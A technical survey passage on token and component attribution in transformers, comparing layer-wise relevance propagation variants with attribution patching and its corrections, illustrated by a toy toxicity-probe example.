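Ali and colleagues tested the attention and normalisation fixes separately. They started with a blank text, restored the tokens in order of relevance, and measured how fast the probability of the correct class rose. On tweets labelled for hate, gradient times input scored 0.772. The attention fix alone raised this to 0.797, the normalisation fix alone to 0.829, and both together to 0.838. On IMDB film reviews, the attention fix alone made the result slightly worse. Most of the improvement therefore came from the normalisation fix, which is the same in both treatments of attention.

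AttnLRP objects that CP-LRP ignores how the model chose where to attend. It splits each product $A_i V_i$ equally between the weight and the value, then carries the weights' half back through the softmax to the attention logits $z_i$:

$$R_{z_i} = z_i\Big(R_{A_i} - A_i\sum_k R_{A_k}\Big).$$

This is gradient times input applied to the softmax alone. When the head's output goes straight into the score, as in the running example, the formula reduces to $R_{z_i} = \tfrac12 z_i A_i (V_i - S)$, where $V_i$ now stands for the token's value along the concept direction and $S$ for the score. A token with a positive logit gets positive relevance if its value is above the head's output, because attending to it raised the score, and negative relevance if its value is below. The relevance of each logit then splits equally between the query and the key, and continues down to the tokens that shaped them.

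The two treatments can assign different relevance to a token such as the opening quotation mark in the harassment example. Suppose the quotation mark influenced the insult's key in an earlier layer and so increased attention to the insult. AttnLRP can include this effect in the quotation mark's relevance, while CP-LRP can include only content that reached the score through values.

The softmax rule doesn't conserve relevance among the logits. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the missing relevance to a hidden bias, because a softmax over $N$ tokens outputs $1/N$ for each even when all its inputs are zero. Earlier versions of LRP enforced conservation by either spreading this bias over the inputs or using the identity rule. In a test on Llama 2-7b with a question about Mount Everest, both options produced relevances as large as $10^{15}$, while AttnLRP and CP-LRP produced relevances between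 −4 and 4.

In the running example, the second token has a logit of zero, but its attention weight has a relevance of 0.125. The identity rule would move that 0.125 to the logit, and the next rule down would have to divide it by zero.

### Starting from a concept score

For a word's logit, the backward pass starts at the top of the model and goes through the output matrix and the final normalisation. A concept score $S = v\cdot h_{\ell,t}$ needs neither. Applying the epsilon rule to the dot product gives each entry $k$ of the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ a starting relevance of

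$$R_k = v_k h_k,$$

and these add up to $S$. All other positions at that layer start with zero. From there the rules are the same as for a logit.

Achtibat and colleagues did something similar by tracing the activations of single neurons. In Phi-1.5, a small language model, one neuron in layer 17 responded most strongly to sentences about cold. The trace attributed its activation to particular words in those sentences. When they disabled this neuron and strongly amplified one for sweets, the model continued "Ice bears live in the" with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". This shows that the neurons affected the output, but it doesn't test whether the trace picked the right words.

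In software, LRP can run as an ordinary gradient calculation with a few changes. Ali and colleagues "detach" the attention weights and the standard deviations, which tells the program to treat them as constants when it computes derivatives. Multiplying the resulting gradient by the input gives the relevance. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which applies LRP to forecasting models, writes the result as

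$$R(x) = x \odot \widetilde{\nabla}_x S,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and the tilde marks the modified gradient (here with the concept score as its target). Arras and colleagues extended the trick to AttnLRP. They write a product as $\tfrac12 ab$ plus a detached copy of $\tfrac12 ab$, which leaves its value unchanged but halves its gradient. This ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original AttnLRP software. Relevance patching, a later method, uses the same modified gradients to estimate the effects of internal components.

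The original library, LXT, replaces gradients with relevances throughout the backward pass. The example on its *Latent Feature Attribution* documentation page uses the predicted word's logit as the starting relevance. For a concept score, the user has to supply the vector with entries $v_k h_k$ at the chosen layer and position instead. The modified-gradient version starts from $v$ because it multiplies by the input at the end.

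The backward pass also gives the relevance of every position at every layer it crosses, which shows roughly where information moved between positions. LXT's example plots these relevances for a small Llama model given the prompt "I have 5 cats and 3 dogs. My cats love to play with my", which the model continues with "dogs". In the first layers, part of the word "cats", the word "dogs" and the start-of-text marker all have relevance. In later layers, nearly all the relevance is at the final "my", where the model predicts the next word. The same plot for a toxicity score would show the layers in which information about the insult reached the probe's position.

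### The running example under both treatments

The score in the running example is $0.75\times4 + 0.25\times1 = 3.25$, which is attention weight times value, summed over the two tokens.

CP-LRP holds the weights constant and assigns each token its term in this sum, which is 3 for the first token and 0.25 for the second. The first token's 3 includes the 0.25 that the leave-one-out effects left over. The first token also gets this 0.25 when the second token is blanked first.

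AttnLRP starts by halving each term. The values get 1.5 and 0.125, and so do the attention weights. The softmax rule then gives the first token's logit

$$R_{z_1} = \ln 3\,(1.5 - 0.75\times 1.625) \approx 0.31,$$

where 1.625 is the total relevance of the two weights. The second token's logit is zero, so it gets nothing. With the query held fixed, all of the 0.31 goes to the first token's key.

| Treatment | First token | Second token | Softmax bias |
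|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 3.00 | 0.25 | – |
| AttnLRP, query fixed | 1.81 | 0.125 | 1.32 |

Under AttnLRP, the bias absorbs 1.32 of the 3.25 points, or about 40% of the score. The first token, the insult, has 94% of what remains, compared with 92% under CP-LRP, so the two treatments rank the tokens the same way and in nearly the same proportions. But they support different claims about the size of the insult's effect, which is 1.81 points under AttnLRP and 3 under CP-LRP.

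In a real model the query isn't fixed, so half of the 0.31 would go to the query and from there to the tokens that shaped the position the probe reads. This would leave the first token with 1.65. With the query fixed, AttnLRP's shares in this example are exactly half of gradient times input, because the same factor of one half applies to the value and the weight. In a deeper network the relevance goes through many such splits, and the shares no longer have this simple relation to the gradient.

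The second token draws attention away from the insult, but CP-LRP and AttnLRP both give it a small positive share of the relevance. CP-LRP does not account for the competition for attention. AttnLRP fails to capture it here because its softmax rule multiplies by the token's logit, which is zero in this example.

### Tests of the two treatments

AttnLRP did best in the deletion tests that Achtibat and colleagues ran on language models in 2024. These tests remove tokens from most to least relevant, then in the reverse order, and a larger gap between the two results is better. On IMDB reviews with Llama 2-7b, the gap was 2.50 for AttnLRP, 1.72 for CP-LRP, 1.23 for integrated gradients and 0.12 for gradient times input. On predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles, AttnLRP scored 10.93 and CP-LRP 7.85.

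The IMDB test resembles concept tracing. Achtibat and colleagues kept Llama 2 frozen and trained only a linear layer on top of it, so the number they explained was in effect the output of a sentiment probe at the last layer.

Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether the most relevant token fell inside the correct answer to a reading-comprehension question. With Flan-T5-XL, it did in 94% of cases for AttnLRP and 91% for CP-LRP. With Mixtral 8x7b, the figures were 96% and 50%. They attribute the larger gap with Mixtral to its additional nonlinear parts, which are gated MLPs and expert layers with their own softmax, so the Mixtral result is only partly evidence about attention.

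Arras and colleagues compared the methods on subject-verb agreement, using sentences where other nouns stand between the subject and the verb. The evidence for a singular or plural verb should lie in the subject, so they traced the difference between the logits of the two verb forms in about 29,000 sentences and checked whether the subject was among the two most relevant tokens. For Llama-3.2-1B, it was in 88% of cases with AttnLRP and 69% with constant attention. AttnLRP also did better on BERT. On GPT2-small, constant attention scored 74% and AttnLRP 70%, while ALTI-Logit, which doesn't follow relevance down through the MLPs, scored 87%. The ranking was the same for the larger GPT2-XL. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the model families differed.

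### The challenge from leave-one-out

You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, raise two objections to AttnLRP. One concerns the product rule. Let $y = x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so that $y = 24$. A program can compute this in two ways:

| Order of multiplication | $R_{x_1}$ | $R_{x_2}$ | $R_{x_3}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1x_2)\,x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
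| $x_1\,(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The function is the same, but the relevances of $x_1$ and $x_3$ change places. This violates implementation invariance, an axiom from Sundararajan and colleagues which requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same attributions. Leave-one-out satisfies the axiom, because setting any of the inputs to zero lowers the output by 24. (Those effects add up to 72, so leave-one-out pays for its invariance by giving up conservation.)

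The problem comes from splitting the product two factors at a time. Achtibat et al. also state their rule for any number of factors, and treating $x_1x_2x_3$ as a single operation would give each input a relevance of 8. You et al. suggest a similar remedy for attention, propagating relevance through larger blocks at once, but they don't develop it.

It is unclear how much this matters in practice. To show the problem in a trained network, You and colleagues removed the softmax from attention, so that a model could multiply queries, keys and values in either order. They built two versions with identical weights to classify small images of digits. AttnLRP's attributions for the two versions correlated at 0.79 with each other, but at only 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out. Integrated gradients gave identical attributions for both versions but correlated at −0.37 with leave-one-out, so invariance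 alone doesn't make a method faithful. In an ordinary transformer, the softmax between the two multiplications prevents this regrouping, but other parts still allow regrouping. For example, an expert layer like Mixtral's can apply its routing weight before or after multiplying the two halves of a gated MLP.

The other objection is that the softmax rule uses the slope of the softmax at the observed logits, which can be a poor guide to what happens when a token is removed. In the running example, the slope predicts that blanking the insult will lower its attention weight by 0.21, but the weight actually falls by 0.25. You et al. argue that the error can be much worse when several logits are large and similar, because the attention then looks flat and the slope carries little information about any one token.

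They tested this with BERT-base on two sentiment datasets, SST (sentences from film reviews) and IMDB. The table gives each method's average correlation with leave-one-out and its result on a deletion measure like the one above.

| Measure | AttnLRP | CP-LRP | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, correlation with leave-one-out | 0.22 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| SST, deletion | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| IMDB, correlation with leave-one-out | 0.25 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
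| IMDB, deletion | 6.36 | 6.75 | 3.14 |

On SST, CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out far better than AttnLRP did, but AttnLRP still led on deletion. On IMDB, CP-LRP was slightly ahead on both measures. Leave-one-out may not be a reliable ground truth, since it did worse on deletion than either LRP method (last column), and on IMDB its gap was less than half of theirs. Long reviews are repetitive, so removing a single word may change little even when the model relies on words of that kind.

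You et al. also applied constant attention to some of BERT's 12 layers and AttnLRP to the others. Most of the gain in correlation came from the middle and later layers, with peaks around layers 6 and 10 on SST, while AttnLRP's rule was sometimes better in early layers. Since they traced the output of the whole network, the result may not hold for a concept score read halfway up a model, which depends only on the layers below it. Their experiments covered only BERT and the toy network. BERT is much smaller than Llama 2-7b and reads text in both directions, so the 2025 results don't overturn the ones from 2024, but they show that the ranking of the two treatments depends on the model and the test.

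Both treatments are still in use. DAVE, a recent method for image models, holds attention constant, according to *Playing the network backward* (2026). *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) uses AttnLRP to find which parts of a prompt contributed to the code a model wrote, and *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies AttnLRP's rules to models that take images as well as text.

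### Relevance for position

A transformer also encodes each token's position. Older models add a position vector to each embedding, so a token's relevance at the bottom of the network combines the relevance of the word with the relevance of its position. Many newer models, including Llama, use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. Earlier LRP methods had no rule for either kind of encoding.

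Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, treat position as a separate input. When the model adds a position vector $P_i$ to an embedding $E_i$, the epsilon rule divides the relevance between them. For rotary encoding, they apply AttnLRP's product rule and give half the relevance of each rotated query and key to the rotation. This can't work with CP-LRP, which passes no relevance to the queries and keys. Finally, they add each token's positional relevance from all layers to the relevance of its embedding.

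On IMDB with Llama 2-7b, restoring tokens in order of relevance gave a score of 0.796, compared with 0.779 for AttnLRP. With Llama 3-8B, scores improved from 0.365 to 0.377 on multiple-choice questions and from 0.559 to 0.562 on next-word prediction. Positional relevance alone did surprisingly well, scoring 0.771 on IMDB and 0.374 on the multiple-choice questions.

Bakish and colleagues discard all negative relevances before adding up the rest, so the final shares no longer add up to the score, even though the rules that produced them conserve relevance. When they removed this step, the result on IMDB fell to 0.759, and AttnLRP was ahead on three of the four measures. Much of the improvement may therefore come from discarding negative relevance rather than from accounting for position. In a concept trace, discarding negative relevance would also hide any word that lowered the score.

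The separation could still be useful. If most of a token's share in a toxicity score is positional, the model was relying on where the word stood, for instance directly before the position the probe reads, and the word itself may explain little of the score.

### Arbitrary computation graphs

LXT needs an adapted copy of each model and so far supports Llama, Gemma, Qwen, BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) presents DynamicLRP, which avoids this by working on the computation graph. This graph is the record of every elementary operation that software such as PyTorch keeps to calculate gradients. New architectures mostly combine the same additions, multiplications and reshapings in new ways, so a rule for each type of operation covers them automatically. With rules for 47 types, DynamicLRP handled 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15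 models, including Whisper, a speech model, and Mamba, which isn't a transformer. A concept score is one more operation in the graph, so a trace could in principle start there without changing the model.

The main difficulty is that the graph doesn't store every value LRP needs. The gradient of $a + b$ is 1 for both inputs, so PyTorch doesn't need to keep $a$ and $b$, but LRP uses their values to divide the relevance between them. When a value is missing, DynamicLRP creates a placeholder, called a promise, and continues down the graph until it finds a stored value from which it can recompute the missing one. It then completes the postponed calculation and passes the relevance on to the point the search had reached. This adds work, but the running time still grows with model size at the same rate as that of an ordinary backward pass.

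On a vision transformer, DynamicLRP matched AttnLRP's deletion score of 1.46 and ran about 60% faster, but used 1.6 GB of memory compared with AttnLRP's 0.96 GB. For that test, Lee and Millan Arias routed relevance only through the values and skipped the softmax, as CP-LRP does. The result therefore supports their software more than AttnLRP's treatment of attention.

High coverage means that a rule exists for nearly every operation, and some of the rules may still suit concept tracing badly. The one that Lee and Millan Arias describe for addition divides relevance by absolute size:

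$$R_a = \frac{|a|}{|a|+|b|}\,R_{a+b}.$$

This rule turns contributions of 3 and −1 into shares of 1.5 and 0.5, and Bach and colleagues showed that such a split is useless. A transformer adds at every residual connection, so under this rule an attention head that lowered the toxicity score could appear to have raised it.

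## Attribution patching and its corrections

LRP divides up a score the model has already produced, whereas patching methods change something inside the model and measure how much the score changes. Measuring these effects exactly takes one model run per change, which is too slow for a large model with many components. Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate all the effects at once. Later work has tried to establish when that estimate is inaccurate and how to correct it.

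### Activation patching

Activation patching is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). It needs a prompt to explain, $x$, and a reference prompt, $x'$, that differs from $x$ in one detail. In the harassment example, $x'$ could be the same text with a harmless word in place of the insult. The two words need the same number of tokens so that every later position lines up.

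The software runs the model on both prompts and stores the activations. It then runs $x$ again, overwrites the activation of one component $n$ with its value from $x'$, and lets the later layers recompute. The effect on the score is

$$I(n) = S\big(x \mid n \leftarrow n(x')\big) - S(x).$$

A component can be an attention head, a single MLP neuron or the whole residual stream at one position. If overwriting a head's output lowers the toxicity score from 5 to 2, the effect is −3, and the head carried much of what distinguishes the two prompts. Features that the prompts share don't contribute to the effect. For example, a head that only detects quotation marks would have an effect of zero here, even if the score depends on it, because both prompts contain the same quotation marks.

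Some researchers patch in the other direction, from the prompt that shows the behaviour into the one that doesn't. Nanda prefers this because it tests whether a single activation is enough to produce the behaviour. He considers that much stronger evidence than showing the activation matters.

In both directions, every component needs its own forward pass. Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla 70B, a language model from Google DeepMind, has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Averaging over many prompts multiplies the number of forward passes.

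### The gradient estimate

Attribution patching avoids these runs by assuming that the score changes in proportion to the activation. A first-order Taylor expansion around the actual activation gives

$$\hat I(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)\cdot\frac{\partial S}{\partial n}\Big|_{x}.$$

One forward pass on each prompt gives the activations, and one backward pass from the score gives the gradient for every component. Each estimate then takes only a subtraction and a dot product. Nanda estimates that attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster than activation patching when applied to every attention head of GPT-2 XL at every position of a 100-token prompt. He adds that this comparison is somewhat unfair, since a researcher could first patch each head at all positions together, then patch individual positions only for the heads that matter.

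Because the estimate is linear, the estimates for the neurons in an MLP layer add up to the estimate for the whole layer. Estimates from different layers can't be added this way, because part of the effect of a head in layer 7 may pass through a head in layer 8 and would be counted twice. Attribution patching therefore has no equivalent of LRP's conservation from layer to layer.

### Concept scores and token evidence

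The derivation does not require $S$ to be an output. For a concept score, the backward pass starts at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ with the gradient $v$, and it does not use the layers above $\ell$.

Starting there also removes one source of error. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured each attention head's direct effect on the next-word logit in GPT-2 Small, meaning the effect that doesn't pass through any other component. The usual shortcut for estimating this effect treats the scale of the final normalisation as fixed, and its error averaged 49% of the size of the effects. A concept score is computed from the residual stream before that normalisation, so a head that adds a vector $c$ to the stream at the probe's position contributes exactly $v\cdot c$ directly. Only the head's effects through other components need estimating.

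To get token evidence, choose the token embeddings as the components. Overwriting the embedding $e_i$ with a reference embedding $e_i'$ amounts to swapping the token, and the first-order estimate of the effect is

$$\hat I_i = (e_i' - e_i)\cdot\frac{\partial S}{\partial e_i}.$$

When the reference embedding is zero, the estimate is gradient times input with the sign reversed. A negative estimate means removing the token would lower the score, so the token counts as evidence for the concept.

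Attribution patching saves much less computation for tokens than for neurons. A 100-token prompt has only 100 embeddings to patch, and each run can stop at layer $\ell$, so exact measurement is often practical for short prompts. The gradient is more useful for finding the internal components on the path from the tokens to the score.

Attribution patching is also hard to apply accurately to tokens. Nanda found the approximation decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, but bad for large ones, such as the residual stream, and a token's embedding is the entire residual stream at its position before the first layer.

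### The running example

Blanking the first token of the running example means moving $a$ from 1 to 0, which lowers the score from 3.25 to 0.50. The true change is −2.75. The gradient at the starting point is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial a} = 4(0.75) + (4-1)(\ln 3)(0.75)(0.25) \approx 3.62,$$

so the first-order estimate is −3.62. The first term is the token's effect through its value and the second is its effect through its attention weight.

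The estimate is too large because the two effects interact. At the starting point, moving attention away from the insult lowers the score, since its value of 4 is higher than the other token's value of 1. Once the insult is blank, its value is 0 and moving attention away from it raises the score. The gradient can't register this reversal, but the second derivative partly can. It is 1.31 at the starting point, and the second-order Taylor estimate adds half of it:

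$$-3.62 + \tfrac12(1.31) \approx -2.96.$$

| Change when blanking | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| True change | −2.75 | −0.25 |
| First-order estimate | −3.62 | −0.25 |
| Second-order estimate | −2.96 | −0.25 |

The score is linear in $b$, so the estimates for the second token are exact.

### Saturated attention and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues looked for components that have a large effect but receive a small estimate. They consider these false negatives more serious than false positives, because a researcher can find and discard false positives by patching the highest-ranked components exactly, but never runs that check on components with small estimates.

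Many of the false negatives were queries and keys. Suppose a head attends to two tokens with logits of 10 and 0. The softmax gives the first a weight of 0.99995, and its slope there is almost zero. If a patch changes the first token's key so that its logit falls to 0, the gradient predicts that the weight will fall by less than 0.001, but it falls by about 0.5.

An improved method, AtP*, handles this by calculating the softmax exactly. For each patched query or key, it recomputes the attention weights and multiplies the change by the gradient of the score with respect to those weights. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

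In the running example, patching only the first token's key moves its logit from $\ln 3$ to 0 while its value stays at 4, which changes the score by −0.75. The ordinary estimate is −0.62, and the AtP* estimate is exactly −0.75 because the score is linear in the attention weights. But correcting the key doesn't correct the estimate for the whole token. Patching only the value changes the score by −3.00, so the two effects add up to −3.75. Patching both together changes the score by −2.75, which is closer to the uncorrected estimate of −3.62. The sum of the separate effects is off by 1.00 because it omits the interaction between the key and the value.

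False negatives also arise when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises the score by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.05, a tenth of the true value.

AtP* reduces this risk with a step called GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. An accidental cancellation is unlikely to occur in every pass. But absolute values don't show whether a component raised or lowered the score, which is a drawback for a concept trace.

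Kramár and colleagues tested these changes on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Using exact attention weights reduced false negatives among attention components the most. GradDrop recovered some neurons with large effects on single prompts, but helped less when they averaged effects over many prompts, since cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt. To check for components that were still missed, they also patched random groups of low-ranked components and used the results to put an upper limit on the effect of any one of them.

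### Normalisation and relevance patching

Nanda described normalisation as a "particularly thorny nonlinearity". Normalisation cancels most changes in a vector's length, so the gradient predicts almost no effect for a patch that points mostly along the vector, however large the patch is.

Baroni and colleagues tested whether this was the main problem. They replaced the standard deviations in GPT-2 Small with fixed numbers, one layer at a time, and trained the model a little after each replacement. The finished model predicted text nearly as well as the original. They then compared attribution patching with activation patching on 480 prompts for indirect object identification (IOI). In this standard task, the model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary".

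Removing normalisation didn't make attribution patching more accurate. Compared with a model that had the same extra training but kept its normalisation, the average improvement per layer was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082. So attribution patching's errors in GPT-2 Small must come mainly from other nonlinear parts.

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, changed the backward pass instead of the model. Relevance patching, or RelP, replaces the gradient with the coefficient $\rho_n$ by which LRP multiplies an activation to get its relevance:

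$$\hat I_{\text{RelP}}(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)\cdot\rho_n.$$

RelP still takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The tested version used LRP's rules for normalisation, activation functions and linear layers, and halved the relevance at gated MLPs in models that have them, but it had no special rule for attention. In the running example, which contains only attention, this version gives the same −3.62 as ordinary attribution patching. Holding the attention weights constant would give −3.00.

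The next table shows how well each method's estimates correlated with activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts. The first number in each cell is for attribution patching and the second is for RelP.

| Component | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large | Gemma2-2B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.753, 0.968 | 0.740, 0.853 | 0.391, 0.769 | 0.230, 0.549 |
| Attention outputs | 0.979, 0.962 | 0.461, 0.965 | 0.942, 0.956 | 0.395, 0.569 |
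| MLP outputs | 0.195, 0.992 | 0.006, 0.956 | 0.910, 0.952 | 0.471, 0.622 |

The gap for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, 0.956 against 0.006, is the largest of the 24 comparisons. Attribution patching did much better on the MLPs of Gemma2-2B, and RelP did much worse on those of Qwen2-7B. For attention outputs, the two methods were within 0.04 of each other in six of the eight models, and RelP was slightly worse in GPT-2 Small. Attribution patching already did well on attention in most models, so RelP had little room to improve on it.

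The residual stream matters most for token evidence, and RelP improved the correlation there in all eight models. But correlation doesn't measure whether the estimates are the right size, since a method that doubled every effect would still have a correlation of 1. RelP could therefore rank a prompt's tokens correctly and still overestimate or underestimate how far the score would fall without them.

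Rezaei Jafari and colleagues applied the rules together, so their results don't show which one was responsible. Baroni and colleagues' experiment suggests that, at least in GPT-2 Small, the rule for activation functions did more than the rule for normalisation.

### Self-repair and GIM

Suppose a prompt contains two equally toxic insults and a head gives each a weight of 0.5. If the head stops attending to one, the softmax moves the weight to the other and the head's output stays the same. Each attention weight therefore looks unimportant by itself, although removing both would change the output completely. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) calls this attention self-repair.

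Gradients have the same blind spot. Let $A_j$ be the attention weight on token $j$, $z_j$ its logit, and $g_j$ the derivative of the score with respect to $A_j$. Then

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial z_j} = A_j\sum_{k\ne j}A_k\,(g_j-g_k).$$

If every token with a substantial weight contributes about equally, the differences $g_j-g_k$ are near zero, so the gradient is too. Edin and colleagues found this pattern in every input they checked, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input. In a concept trace, this pattern would hide tokens that direct attention towards the insults, though the insults themselves would still get credit through their values.

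Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) recomputes the softmax in the backward pass at a temperature of 2, dividing the logits by 2. This makes the attention weights more even and gives more weight to tokens whose contributions differ, so the gradient no longer vanishes. GIM also adopts two rules from LRP, treating the standard deviation in normalisation as fixed and halving the gradient at products.

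They justify the halving with a small example. Suppose an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, whose product is 180. Setting the input to zero reduces the product by 180, but the gradient-based estimate of the drop is 360, because it includes the full product twice, once through the query and once through the key.

Halving is exact in that example because both factors fall to zero. In the running example, blanking the insult removes its value completely but only lowers its attention weight from 0.75 to 0.50. With the query fixed, halving changes the estimate from −3.62 to −1.81. The true change, −2.75, lies between the two. The higher temperature barely changes that.

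Edin and colleagues also used GIM to attribute predictions to tokens, with the whitespace token as the reference. They measured how far the prediction weakened after they removed the highest-ranked tokens. On HateXplain, a hate speech dataset and one of the six they used, GIM did better than AttnLRP on Llama-3.1-8B (0.65 against 0.60) and worse on Llama-3.2-3B (0.64 against 0.70). Across all the datasets and models, GIM won more often than it lost.

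Most of GIM's advantage on HateXplain came from the parts it shares with LRP. Leaving out the halving lowered the result in all five models tested this way, in one case from 0.80 to 0.17. Leaving out the temperature change changed the result by 0.05 or less in four of the five models and lowered it from 0.63 to 0.50 in the fifth.

On other datasets, holding the standard deviation constant mattered too. On yes-or-no questions with Llama-3.2-1B, the result fell from 0.69 to 0.36 without this step. This is consistent with the findings of Baroni and colleagues, who compared the estimated and measured effects of single patches. Edin and colleagues removed many tokens together, and the method that best estimates the effect of one change may not give the best ranking of tokens to remove together.

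That difference affects accuracy. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that GIM estimated the effects of single components less accurately than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 tests. Edin and colleagues themselves say that the right estimate depends on the causal question, and that GIM assumes every patch disturbs all the interacting attention weights together. Someone who wants to know what a toxicity score would be without one particular word is asking about a single change, even if that word influences several attention weights.

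### Errors from the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang asked where the error comes from. Write $\delta = n(x')-n(x)$ for the patch and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the component's activation. The error of the first-order estimate is

$$I(n) - \hat I(n) = \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta + \Phi(\delta),$$

where $\Phi$ collects the higher-order terms. The matrix $H$ depends on everything between the component and the score, including all the later layers.

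A correction that needs less compute would use only the curvature of the component's own activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times this local curvature, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the local value produced errors above 750%. They conclude that local repairs, including those in AtP* and GIM, are incomplete. They tested the outputs of attention heads, MLP neurons and MLP layers. The exact softmax in AtP* can still be worthwhile for queries and keys, which feed straight into a nonlinear step.

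Theenter term $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta$ can be calculated without building the matrix $H$. One backward pass gives the gradient. Differentiating the dot product of the gradient with $\delta$ gives the vector $H\delta$, and taking the dot product of that vector with $\delta$ gives $\delta^{\top}H\delta$. Adding half of this value to the first-order estimate gives the corrected estimate, as in the running example.

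The same term serves as a warning. Zhang and Wang's reliability score divides its size by the size of the original estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2\,|\hat I(n)|}.$$

A value near 0 means the correction is small, and a value near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. For the first token in the running example, $\tilde R$ is 0.65/3.62, or 0.18, while the actual error is 24% of the estimate.

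On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components, including 89% of those with errors above 50%. Only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. In GPT-2, a head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by its true effect on the IOI task but 27th by attribution patching. The head's reliability score was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

A second-order estimate can still fail if the patch is large. The multi-step version divides the patch into $K$ equal steps and recalculates the gradient and curvature at the start of each one. The error shrinks roughly as $1/K^2$. In the running example, the error is 0.87 without correction, 0.21 with one step, and 0.05 with two steps, which give an estimate of −2.80.

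The table shows errors for the five attention heads or other components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

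On Pythia-410M, correcting in a single step more than doubled the error. The correction overshot because the patches were too large for a second-order expansion. Using five steps brought the error to only about four points below its uncorrected level.

The method does worse on factual recall. Five steps barely reduced the error on Llama-3.1-8B, and reduced it only from 60.8% to 56.9% on Gemma-2-9B. Integrated gradients, which also follows the patch in small steps, plateaued at almost the same error on the smaller models. If the score is smooth, both methods should reach the exact answer with enough steps, so the plateau suggests that the score changes abruptly along the path or that the estimated patch differs from the measured one.

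Another difficulty is that the second-order term needs a separate calculation for each component, whereas attribution patching covers all components with a single backward pass. Zhang and Wang put each calculation at about one forward and two backward passes, while activation patching measures the same component exactly with one forward pass. They report that correcting only the flagged components captured 97% of the benefit with 28% of the computation. But $\tilde R$ already contains the second-order term, so anyone who has calculated $\tilde R$ for every component has already done the computation for the one-step correction.

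### Correcting with exact measurements

In a follow-up from October 2026, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang patch a small number of components exactly and use the errors they find to correct the estimates for the rest. They call the method Guided-AP.

Guided-AP relies on the fact that, on a single prompt, the estimates for many components are wrong in the same direction. It sorts the components of a layer by the size of their estimates, patches a sample from every part of the ranking, and takes the median error. It then adds this median to every estimate it hasn't checked and uses the rest of its budget to measure exactly the components with the largest estimates.

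Zhang and colleagues tested this on the MLP neurons of Gemma-2-9B, making 256 exact measurements in each layer of 14,336 neurons. The comparison method used the same running time to measure the neurons with the largest estimates exactly, and left the other estimates uncorrected. Guided-AP's average error was 17% lower on IOI, 26% lower on factual completion and 20% lower on subject-verb agreement. Samples of 32 or 64 neurons were enough to estimate the median.

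The sample has to be representative. Taking the median error from only the neurons with the largest estimates and applying it to the rest raised the average error in eight of nine settings, and nearly doubled it on IOI with Gemma.

Guided-AP can also learn corrections from earlier prompts, since the errors for a given attention head tend to be similar throughout a task. In Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, these corrections reduced the error in the heads' average effects on factual completion by 75% to 79%, without any exact measurements on the new prompts. But they raised the error by 52% for Qwen2.5-7B on IOI, and did not clearly reduce it on subject-verb agreement. Where the corrections helped, Zhang and colleagues estimate that they would save as much computation as they took to learn after 500 to 2,700 prompts.

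A safety monitor that applies the same toxicity probe to thousands of prompts would fit these conditions well, at least for finding the heads that usually feed the probe. Tokens, unlike heads, change from prompt to prompt, so an error learned for one token may not carry over to the next text. Within a single prompt, the errors of different tokens might share a sign, as the errors of neurons in one layer do. In the running example they don't, because the estimate is wrong for the first token and exact for the second.

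### Tests on concept scores

The experiments on AtP*, GIM, RelP and the two corrections by Zhang's group all measured effects on the model's output, usually the log probability of the correct next word or the difference between two logits. None used a concept score. Even *Conversations* (2025), which studies steering vectors, located components by their effect on the difference between a desired and an undesired word.

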